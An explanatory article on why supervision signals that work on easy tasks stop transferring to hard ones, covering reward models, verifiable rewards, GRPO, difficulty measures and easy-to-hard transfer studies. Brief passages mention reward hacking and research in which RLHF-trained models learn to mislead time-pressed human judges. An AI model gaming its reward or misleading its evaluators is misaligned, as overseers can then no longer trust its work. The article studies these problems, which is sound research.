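# Why supervision signals that work on easy tasks stop transferring to hard ones

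## Training signals and the ways a task can be hard

A supervision signal is any information that shows a model during training which outputs are better than others. For a language model, that information can be a worked example, a person's preference between two answers, a score from another model or the result of an automatic check. Developers can supply these signals most reliably for short tasks with results that are easy to check. On work that is more difficult, longer or harder to judge, further training on the same signals often stops improving the work or only makes it look better. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI on work that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided.

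### One problem, three signals

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. Developers then train the model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, to give useful answers. One school word problem is enough to illustrate the main methods. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) includes one from GSM8k, a public collection of such problems. John hires a driver to take him to work and back, 30 miles each way, five days a week for 50 weeks. The driver charges $2 a mile and gets a bonus of $150 a month. How much does John pay in a year? The 60 miles cost $120 a day, or $30,000 over 250 days, and twelve bonuses add $1,800, so he pays $31,800.

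To provide a demonstration, a person writes out a solution to a problem. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make each token of the solution more probable given the problem and the preceding tokens, so the network learns to imitate the solution. This method requires someone who can write a good solution, and it provides no information about how bad any other solution would be.

To train from preferences, developers have the policy write two answers. Suppose one reaches $31,800 and the other forgets the journey home and reaches $16,800. A judge, meaning whoever or whatever evaluates an output, picks the better one. People cannot read every answer that a policy writes during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers in the judge's place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the change as replacing hand-written reward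 functions with learned preference models. The standard way to fit one, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ has a hidden score $r$, and that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model gives the correct answer 2 and the faulty one 0.5, it predicts that the judge will choose the correct one 82% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge chooses the correct answer, the loss is 0.20, but it would be 1.70 if the scores were swapped. Training lowers this loss over many pairs. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model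 scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.) Nobody has to work out John's bill at any stage. The reward model learns to predict what judges prefer, so if hurried judges tend to pick the answer with the better-looking layout, it learns to give higher scores for layout.

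With a verifiable reward, a program extracts the final number from the policy's answer and compares it with 31,800. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The policy writes several attempts, and the update makes those that scored above average more likely. This is an outcome reward, a score for the final result alone, so an attempt with two mistakes that cancel out still earns 1. A process reward, which scores each step, could catch the mistakes, provided someone or something can judge the steps. A policy that never reaches 31,800 gets zero every time and learns nothing from the check.

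*RLBFF* (2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, describes human feedback and verifiable rewards as the main kinds of reinforcement learning used after a language model's initial training. It describes human preferences as versatile and rule-based checks as precise. For example, a person can compare two condolence letters, but a program has no correct answer to check them against.

### Four kinds of difficulty

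A task can be hard in at least four ways, and John's bill is easy in all of them. A task is hard to solve when few people or models find a good answer. It is hard to judge when the available judges are systematically wrong about which answers are good. It can also have a long horizon, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need, even if no single step is difficult. Finally, a task can be only partly specified, so that the instructions or the grading rule leave out some of what the person wants.

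How hard a task is to solve often differs from how hard its solution is to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes many trials to solve, though anyone can check a finished grid at once. Computer scientists have formalized a similar distinction. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains NP as the class of problems with solutions that a computer can verify efficiently. The P versus NP question is whether a computer could also find all of those solutions efficiently. In contrast to Sudoku, adding two 900-digit numbers involves only easy steps, but checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Other things are far easier to produce than to check, such as Wei's example of a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds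 to propose and years to test.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, said in a talk that proposals for scalable oversight share the idea that evaluation should be easier than generation (Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This is true of Sudoku, where a solution is easier to check than to find, but not of the diet, so anyone who relies on the idea has to ask which of the two a given task resembles.

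Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests does the same for much code. Wei breaks ease of checking into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality as well as passed or failed. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As evidence, he notes that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are easy to verify and have been solved. But he also notes that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because nobody has a comparable record for tasks that never became benchmarks. The forum post *benchmarking real work* similarly concludes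 that benchmarks overestimate what models can do, because tasks that suit a benchmark also tend to suit training.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute uses writing a good company culture document as an example of partial specification. No one can list everything that makes such a document good. Griffin adds that a company might still measure the document's effect later, in profit. Profit would be a real signal, but it would be slow and would also reflect many other causes.

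### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike has also proposed a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) define its two ends in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. On a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or coding an experiment, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Leike's examples in the 2024 talk include which of two assistant replies is less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. He assumes that these questions have right answers, but that trainers usually have no access to them. Some properties may not have a single right answer. For example, a rater asked how helpful a reply is may regard two different ratings as correct, depending on how they read the instructions.

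A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for deciding whether a picture contains a bus, yet people recognise buses easily. Bowkis and colleagues include writing in this group because readers can give a reliable training signal for it. They contrast these tasks with judging what a piece of research implies, which whole fields have often got wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, despite the lack of supporting evidence.

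Their definition of a hard-to-supervise task requires judgement to be *systematically* flawed. This matters because adding judges can correct random error but not systematic error. If five judges each pick the better answer 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time, and more judges would raise that figure. If instead some feature of the answers misleads all of them, so that each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and more judges would lower that figure.

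A single task can have both crisp and fuzzy parts. A reader who commented on Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy decisions, such as how to structure the code for legibility and which patterns in the results to mention. Even if the final tests are crisp, they may not grade any of these decisions. In the essay, Leike reports that his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. He is not sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for do not benefit from reasoning.

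### Measuring difficulty

Experiments on easy and hard cases need a way to sort them, and Hase and colleagues use seven measures. Six are based on human notions of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of cognitive skill a question demands, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly models predict the right answer after training on increasing amounts of data. In their split of GSM8k, problems with two or three steps count as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. In ARC, a set of American school science questions, those from grades 3 to 5 are easy and those from grade 8 are hard. For longer work, such as software projects, evaluators often measure difficulty by the time a skilled person would need, and report the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

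A different approach ignores human opinion and counts which models succeed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and applied item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, with models in the place of pupils. They used its simplest version, the Rasch model. Each model $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, each problem $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on how far ability exceeds difficulty:

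$$P(\text{model } j \text{ solves problem } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when its ability equals the problem's difficulty. A model of ability 1 solves a problem of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and a problem of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. The formula has the same shape as Bradley–Terry, with a model and a problem as the two contestants. A fitting program takes the table of right and wrong answers and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain it. If every model attempts every problem, ranking the problems by difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by how many models failed, but the Rasch model also puts problems and models on a common scale.

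Human and model-based measures of difficulty agree poorly. Kordi and colleagues compared them by rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the problems in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps reached 0.49 in GSM8k but -0.08 in MATH, and most other correlations were weak. A set of questions classed as easy by school grade can therefore contain many that are hard for models, which may be one reason studies of easy-to-hard training disagree.

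All the measures that use success rates require somebody to already know the right answers. They grade how hard a task is to solve, and cannot be calculated reliably when the answers are hard to judge. Human ratings do not fully avoid this problem, since experts also make labelling mistakes. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people with or studying for a doctorate can err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems, even though the problems have objective answers.

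### What counts as transfer

Suppose a developer has good labels for easy cases and wants good performance on hard ones. To find out whether the easy labels help, Hase and colleagues compare three runs, all on the same hard test cases: a model with no training on the task, the same model after training on easy cases, and the same model after training on correctly labelled hard cases. Transfer is the improvement that the easy training brings on the hard cases. They express it as a share of the improvement that hard training would have brought:

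$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Untrained}}$$

If the untrained model gets 40% of the hard questions right, easy training raises that to 52% and hard training raises it to 55%, then easy training achieves 12 of the 15 points gained from hard training, a share of 80%. The share is 100% when easy labels work as well as hard ones and 0% when they don't help. It can be negative if easy training lowers accuracy, and it can exceed 100% if the easy labels are cleaner or more plentiful than the hard ones.

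When hard training adds only one point over the floor, a one-point fluctuation in the easy run can move the ratio from 0% to 100%. The ratio also depends on the choice of floor. Studies of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's error-prone labels, use the weaker model's score. With a floor of 30% instead of 40%, the same 52% would count as 88% recovered. Hase and colleagues prefer to use the untrained strong model's score because that model often beats the trained weak one. Computing the ratio also requires correct labels for hard cases, which a developer lacks when the question of transfer becomes urgent. Experiments therefore use tasks with known answers and withhold those answers from training.

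A developer's goals affect what a policy does on a hard task through several steps. A person or an automated system judges outputs, a reward model may learn from those judgements, a training algorithm uses the scores to update the policy, and the policy carries those changes over to new cases. When the signal stops helping, this process may have failed at any of five main points, or at several of them together.

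- Judges may be too limited to tell good answers from bad on hard cases, so that training rewards the bad ones.
- Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model trained on and those it meets later, may leave a reward model scoring answers unlike any it has learned from.
- An automatic check may be incomplete, which opens the way to reward hacking: the policy gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve.
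- On a long task, credit assignment may fail, because one score at the end gives little information about which of several hundred actions caused the result.
- Preference data may be too narrow, with comparisons between short chat replies standing in for judgements about long agent work that no one collected.

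## How far training on easy problems carries to harder ones

Researchers can study distribution shift separately from judge error by training a model on easy questions with correct labels and testing it on hard ones. Correct labels rule out the possibility that a judge rewarded bad answers during training, so a poor result on the hard questions must come from the difference between the two sets of questions or from training that taught the model too little.

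### Early results

Hase and colleagues ran their version of the experiment mainly on Llama-2-70b, a model Meta released in 2023. Besides ARC and GSM8k, they used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts, and part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. They took the mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science questions from MMLU, using the high-school questions as the easy set and the college questions as the hard set.

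They supplied the labels in three ways. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt before the test question. A linear probe uses the network's internal activations $z$ for each answer option to compute a score $w \cdot z$, then picks the option with the highest score. Training the probe adjusts only the weights $w$, so neither of these methods changes the network. QLoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. The probe and QLoRA runs each used 160 training questions, whether easy or hard, so that neither difficulty level had more training data.

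With in-context learning, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap between no training and training on hard examples, on every human measure of difficulty in the main experiment. On ARC and MMLU, easy and hard examples worked equally well. QLoRA gave results in the same range on three of the datasets, but easy training carried over less well on GSM8k. The share recovered on MMLU was close to 100% for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so transfer did not depend on model size within that range.

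Labeling easy questions can even be a better use of a budget than labeling hard ones. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one and compared probes trained on equal budgets. More often than not, the larger set of easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard ones. They also added errors to the labels, at twice the rate for hard questions. On MMLU, easy data worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

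A further experiment widened the difference in difficulty by taking the training examples from ARC while still testing on the college questions. With in-context learning, eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade questions recovered 57%. It is surprising that third-grade questions help at all with college science, but the drop suggests that transfer weakens as the difference in difficulty grows.

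Competition mathematics is a more demanding test, since the model has to produce a solution instead of choosing one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a dataset that sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. They took two sizes of Llemma, an open model with extra training in mathematics, and gave them solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

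Fine-tuning only on solutions to easy problems gave slightly lower accuracy than fine-tuning on all levels. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of 500 test problems after training on easy ones, compared with 35.4% after training on all levels. With a different set of solutions, PRM800K, it solved 24.8% and 25.6%. However, these percentages cover all five difficulty levels, and nearly half of the test problems are easy.

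Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a reward model would transfer better than a policy. They trained reward models on easy problems, partly with process rewards, and used them to choose among many attempts at each test problem. The usual method without a reward model is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. Weighted voting instead adds up the reward model's scores for each answer. If three attempts reach 12 with a score of 0.2 each, and two reach 15 with a score of 0.9 each, majority voting picks 12 and weighted voting picks 15. Re-ranking 1,024 attempts per problem in this way brought the 34-billion model to 52.5%, compared with at most 46.0% for majority voting over 256 attempts after easy-only fine-tuning. Weighted voting also had a larger advantage on the harder problems, and Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators transfer better than generators.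 These results show that a reward model trained on easy problems is useful on hard ones, but not that it works as well as one trained on hard problems. Step-scoring reward models can also fail on answers unlike those in their training data.

They then used the reward models to train the 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on its first attempt after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the runs marked "all problems", the model also trained on hard problems, and only the reward model trained on easy problems scored those attempts.

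| Training, with labels for levels 1 to 3 only | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on PRM800K | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| then PPO on easy problems, final answers only | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| then PPO on all problems, with process rewards | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| then PPO on easy problems, final answers only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
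| then PPO on all problems, with process rewards | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The best run scored 34.0%, compared with the previous best of 33.0% for reinforcement learning on all levels. But most of the improvement came on the easy problems. In the MetaMath runs, accuracy rose by almost ten points on levels 1 to 3 and by 1.1 points on levels 4 and 5. The test contains about 260 hard problems, so 1.1 points is three more solutions, which could easily be chance. In the PRM800K runs, the gain on hard problems was 2.7 points, or about seven solutions. The re-ranking result is therefore much better evidence for transfer to hard problems than the reinforcement learning result.

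A smaller experiment on programming problems supported the same conclusion as the re-ranking. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on introductory problems, and it then fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single attempt at each. The figure rose to 10.7% when a reward model, also trained only on introductory problems, chose the best of 16 attempts. On competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three (1% to 3%).

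### Ten levels of difficulty instead of two

Both experiments used models from 2023 and compared broad groups of easy and hard problems. In November 2025, Kordi and colleagues published a more detailed test. They used their Rasch difficulty scores to sort each of six benchmarks into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested each on the other nine. The results for each model and benchmark form a grid, where each cell shows the change in accuracy from before fine-tuning.

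Transfer shrank as the distance between bins grew. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on nearby easy bins, but its accuracy fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. At large distances, accuracy sometimes dropped below the model's score before training. This happened in both directions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions.

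Transfer between difficulty levels varied by benchmark. Fine-tuning on any difficulty bin of ARC had almost no effect on the other bins. On GSM8k, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer and the Llama models showed almost none. Larger models scored higher overall, but their gains from fine-tuning carried no further across difficulty levels than those of smaller models.

The difficulty scores seem reliable. When Kordi and colleagues recalculated them from a random quarter of the models, the order of the problems hardly changed. They also checked whether the hardest bins were full of wrong labels, and found only five mislabelled problems in the hardest bin of GSM8k, under 4%. The small training sets are a greater concern. Each bin holds a tenth of a benchmark, which is 117 questions for ARC and about 76 for MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. On two further benchmarks, with fewer than 55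 examples per bin, the models showed no meaningful evidence of learning the task, and the main results exclude both. Weak training may therefore explain some of the weak transfer on the smaller benchmarks, but it is less likely to explain the results on MMLU-Pro, which has about 1,200 questions per bin.

### Experiments that favoured hard examples

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a training set to label when the budget covers only a tenth. Before training, they had their models attempt each problem several times and measured difficulty by the share of correct attempts. They then trained on the easiest, the hardest, a middle or a random tenth using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. On GSM8k, training on the easiest tenth raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, while training on the hardest tenth raised it by 39.4. The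 gains were 3.5 and 34.2 points for Qwen3-4B, and 14.9 and 37.3 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

The way GRPO calculates its update explains much of this. Like the update in the example of John's bill, it favours the attempts at a problem that score above the group's average. The strength of the push on attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, depends on its advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

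If six of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets -1.73. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A policy that solves a problem half the time will produce both correct and wrong attempts in 99% of groups of eight, but one that solves it 99% of the time will do so in only 8%. The policy also learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so the most valuable problems are hard ones that it can sometimes solve.

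Pikus and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B was trained on GSM8k, 34% of training steps on the hardest tenth of problems had mixed results, compared with 4% on the easiest tenth. They also trained a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, which still failed many of the easiest problems. For that model, the advantage of training on hard examples shrank to 3.8 points, with gains of 40.3 points from the hardest tenth and 36.5 from the easiest. The stronger models had learned little from the easy problems because they could already solve them.

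Pikus and colleagues tested on all of GSM8k, not just its hard problems, so they asked a different question from Hase and colleagues. They also tested transfer to harder work on 15 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Given eight attempts at each question, Qwen3-4B solved five at least once before training, six after training on the hardest tenth of the training problems, and five after training on the easiest tenth. A difference of one question is not evidence that either training set transfers better.

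The "hard" problems here are still grade-school arithmetic, which people can label easily. Problems that are easy for people but hard for a model are useful to a developer with limited labels, because they provide both correct labels and something for the model to learn.

A newer experiment removed the advantage of hard examples by changing the signal. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model grades every token of it. If $h_t$ is the text so far and $y_t$ the student's next token, the grade is

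$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid h_t)$$

Training makes a token more likely when the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, whether or not either of them reaches the right answer. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher always solved, 25,000 that it never solved in four attempts, or a random 25,000. All three sets led to nearly the same accuracy on competition problems. Even training on grade-school problems from GSM8K gave over 80% of the random set's improvement.

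Easy problems can therefore provide a lot of information under one supervision signal and almost none under another. But distillation needs a teacher that is already better at the hard task, so it cannot by itself take a model beyond what an existing model can do.

### Why the findings disagree

The four main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Basis of the difficulty ratings | Training | Main comparison |
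|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human measures, in broad groups | Prompts, probes and fine-tuning | Untrained and hard-trained models, on hard questions |
| Sun and colleagues | Five competition levels, in two groups | Fine-tuning, re-ranking and reinforcement learning | Models trained on all levels, mostly on a mixed test |
| Kordi and colleagues | Results of thousands of models, in ten bins | Fine-tuning | The same model before training, bin by bin |
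| Pikus and colleagues | The trained model's own success rate | Reinforcement learning | The same model before training, on a mixed test |

Human and model-based difficulty ratings agree poorly, which can make transfer look easier than it is. One third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The question is in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A model trained on third-grade questions therefore also trains on some problems that are hard for models. The mismatch is reversed in MATH, where Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems. Sun and colleagues would have counted even Kordi and colleagues' easiest bin as hard.

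The choice of difficulty rating is unlikely to fully explain why transfer is best between problems of equal difficulty. *Easy2Hard-Bench* estimates difficulty from people's attempts on some datasets and models' attempts on others, and according to Kordi and colleagues, it found the same pattern.

Splitting problems into ten bins also reveals a decline that two or three groups can hide, because broad groups can average good transfer across small difficulty gaps with poor transfer across large ones. Hase and colleagues did find a decline when they moved from eighth-grade to third-grade training questions, and Kordi and colleagues consider their own result consistent with this.

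The studies also started from different models, which may matter as much as the ratings. In the main experiments of Hase and colleagues, Llama-2-70b was a base model, trained only to predict text. Kordi and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which already had extensive training in answering questions. Suppose a base model trained on easy problems recovers 80% of the gap, as in the earlier example where hard training raised accuracy from 40% to 55%. An instruction-tuned version might score 55% from the start and stay there whatever it trains on. Its grid would show no transfer because there was nothing left to gain. This could explain the near-zero results on ARC, but not the harm at long distances or the better results from neighbouring bins.

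Some studies measure transfer in a way that makes it look worse than it is. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), on logical deduction, defines the generalisation gap as accuracy at the trained difficulties minus accuracy at larger ones. Its models did worse on larger problems even before training, so part of such a gap comes from the larger problems being harder.

The form of the answer also affects transfer. Three of Hase and colleagues' datasets are multiple choice, and the one that requires a worked solution, GSM8k, showed the weakest transfer under fine-tuning. A model solving an eight-step problem has to carry out every step rather than recognise the right answer among four options, and a training set of two-step problems contains no examples of keeping track of that many steps.

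Finally, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model differently. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a given solution $y^*$ to a problem $x$, and its gradient can be rewritten as an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side has the form of a reinforcement learning update. The demonstrated answer gets a reward of $1/\pi$, and every other answer gets zero. A demonstrated solution to which the model assigns a probability of 50% gets a reward of 2, while one at 1% gets 100. Fine-tuning therefore gives the most weight to the demonstrated solutions that the model is least likely to write. *On the Generalization of SFT* argues that this implicit reward is one reason fine-tuning generalises less well than reinforcement learning.

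Kordi and colleagues had a similar problem when they fine-tuned models on the solutions that come with MATH. Every model's accuracy fell well below its starting point, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones that Qwen and Llama models had written. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) directly compared training methods on planning problems, training Qwen models on 802 of the simpler problems and testing them on more complex ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on the complex problems, and GRPO did best overall.

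### Does easy training draw out skills the model already has?

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. Large language models see a great deal of science and mathematics in pretraining, so a few examples may be enough to prompt them to give correct answers rather than merely plausible text. If so, easy examples should also work for hard questions, because the standard of correctness is the same for both.

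Their own experiments support this. Ten examples in a prompt are far too few to teach college physics. In-context learning and linear probes also leave the network's weights unchanged, so whatever distinguishes right from wrong answers to hard questions must already be in the network. Showing the model the answer format, such as replying with a single letter, does not explain the whole effect. When Hase and colleagues wrote prompts in the right format with trivially simple questions, accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples.

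The explanation also fits results from other groups. If instruction-tuned models have already had their knowledge drawn out, further easy training should add little, as Kordi and colleagues found on ARC. Li and colleagues found that distillation worked best when teacher and student came from the same base model, typically with the teacher being a version of the student after more reinforcement learning. Such a student trained only on short problems but came close to its teacher even on long ones built by chaining several short problems together. A stronger teacher from a different base model produced a weaker student, with almost no gain on the long problems. We would expect this if the student already had most of the necessary abilities, although Li and colleagues more cautiously attribute it to compatibility between the two models.

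If the explanation is right, a model that lacks a skill should not gain it from easy examples that do not contain it. Researchers can test this with small models because they can control the training data. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, that learned arithmetic from positive single digits only. They could not extend it to zero, whether or not they had first been pretrained on ordinary text. But the pretrained models needed only about half as many examples of zero to reach the same accuracy.

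*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports a similar failure on larger versions of a familiar task. Very small models learned tasks such as finding the deepest path in a structure from problems within a single range of length and depth. They were nearly perfect within that range but failed on longer problems, and more severely on deeper ones. Training them to write out intermediate steps almost always helped, so part of what they lacked was a procedure that works on larger problems.

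Full-sized language models can lack skills as well, especially for tasks that pretraining text hardly covers. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles and games presented as grids of symbols. Their language model began with a success rate of zero on Sudoku. A much smaller network learned the game by trial and error, and training the language model to imitate a record of that network's play raised its success rate to 0.29. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.97. Wang and colleagues think the model had to learn the rules through imitation before reinforcement learning could activate its ability to plan with them.

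Other results fit the elicitation explanation less well. If easy examples elicited a general ability, their exact difficulty should matter little, yet in both Hase and colleagues' widest test and Kordi and colleagues' grids, transfer declines as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grows. Elicitation alone also doesn't explain why training on correct answers should make a model worse. Narrow training may instead teach habits that suit one kind of problem, such as answering quickly, and these could displace better habits on another kind. The planning experiment gives some support for this. Training improved performance on more complex problems of the same form. A general ability to plan should also carry over when the procedures are expressed in a different representation, but *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found gains close to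 zero, or even losses, in that case.

The elicitation explanation therefore seems largely right for short questions about subjects the model has studied, and incomplete elsewhere. To predict transfer with it, a developer would need to know whether a model has the skill a hard task requires. Repeated failure does not reliably show that the skill is missing. *Hard or Just Unreached?* examined problems from GSM8k and MATH that a model had failed six times in a row with ordinary random sampling. Six attempts with a different decoding method, which slightly altered the model's internal activations and used the same amount of computation, solved between 10% and 23% of them.

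*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) found hidden ability in a model by rewriting open-ended problems it had failed to solve into easier forms, such as multiple choice or filling in a partly given answer. The model solved some of these and was fine-tuned on its correct attempts. It then solved 11.1% of the original open-ended problems after training on four-option questions, 15.5% after ten-option questions and 18.9% after the fill-in form. The model may have remembered some answers, since these were the same problems, but its performance also held up fairly well on a separate set. The method still requires the correct answers to the hard problems, both to write the options and to recognise correct attempts.

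Memorisation could also explain part of the earlier results. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule out that their test questions and answers had appeared in the pretraining data. If they had, easy examples might have helped a model recall hard answers that it could not have worked out. An unsolved scientific question has no known answer to recall, and Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to such questions. The same uncertainty about what the model has already learned applies to weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation, which are meant to work without reliable labels.

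## Judges who cannot tell good work from bad

The experiments on easy-to-hard training used correct labels from answer keys. Most of the work developers want from models has no answer key, so judges have to supply the labels. Judges approve some wrong answers (false approvals) and reject some correct ones (false rejections), and both mistakes become part of the training signal.

### How judges go wrong

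Sometimes a judge has too little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which would take most readers about a quarter of an hour to read. The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would have made them wrong half the time. Even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time.

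A judge may also lack expertise. Someone who cannot follow a proof can still compare its last line with an answer key, but without the key they have to rely on how competent the proof looks.

A judge who cannot see the evidence will not judge better with more time or skill. *OSReward* (2026) examines models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. On tasks of more than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed attempts they approved rose from 20% to 37%. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, so they could not confirm that an agent had done everything a long task required.

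Finally, a judge can miss an error that looks convincing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) analyzes model judges on grid puzzles, where a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. In 89% to 100% of false approvals, the judge had adopted the answer's rule and rerun the answer's own worked examples, without checking the rule against the grid to be solved. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), the largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged only 29.3% of solutions that contained a plausible made-up fact, compared with 2.0% of intact solutions. Larger models may do better on this test.

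### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A tired judge who presses the wrong button at a constant rate makes random errors. An error is systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

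Suppose that $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that $\tilde r$ is the reward the judge gives. If the judge falsely approves a share $a$ of wrong answers and falsely rejects a share $b$ of correct ones, at random, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r$$

A judge who accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones gives them average rewards of 0.9 and 0.2. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so only the difference of 0.7 matters. This difference is $J = 1-a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the judge's two error rates, and it gives the strength of the training signal relative to a perfect judge's. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds a further factor. When $J$ is zero the policy learns nothing, and when it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

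Random errors therefore mostly slow learning down, and more labels average them out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a $J$ of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30% of the rewards, even though the formula predicts only slower learning.

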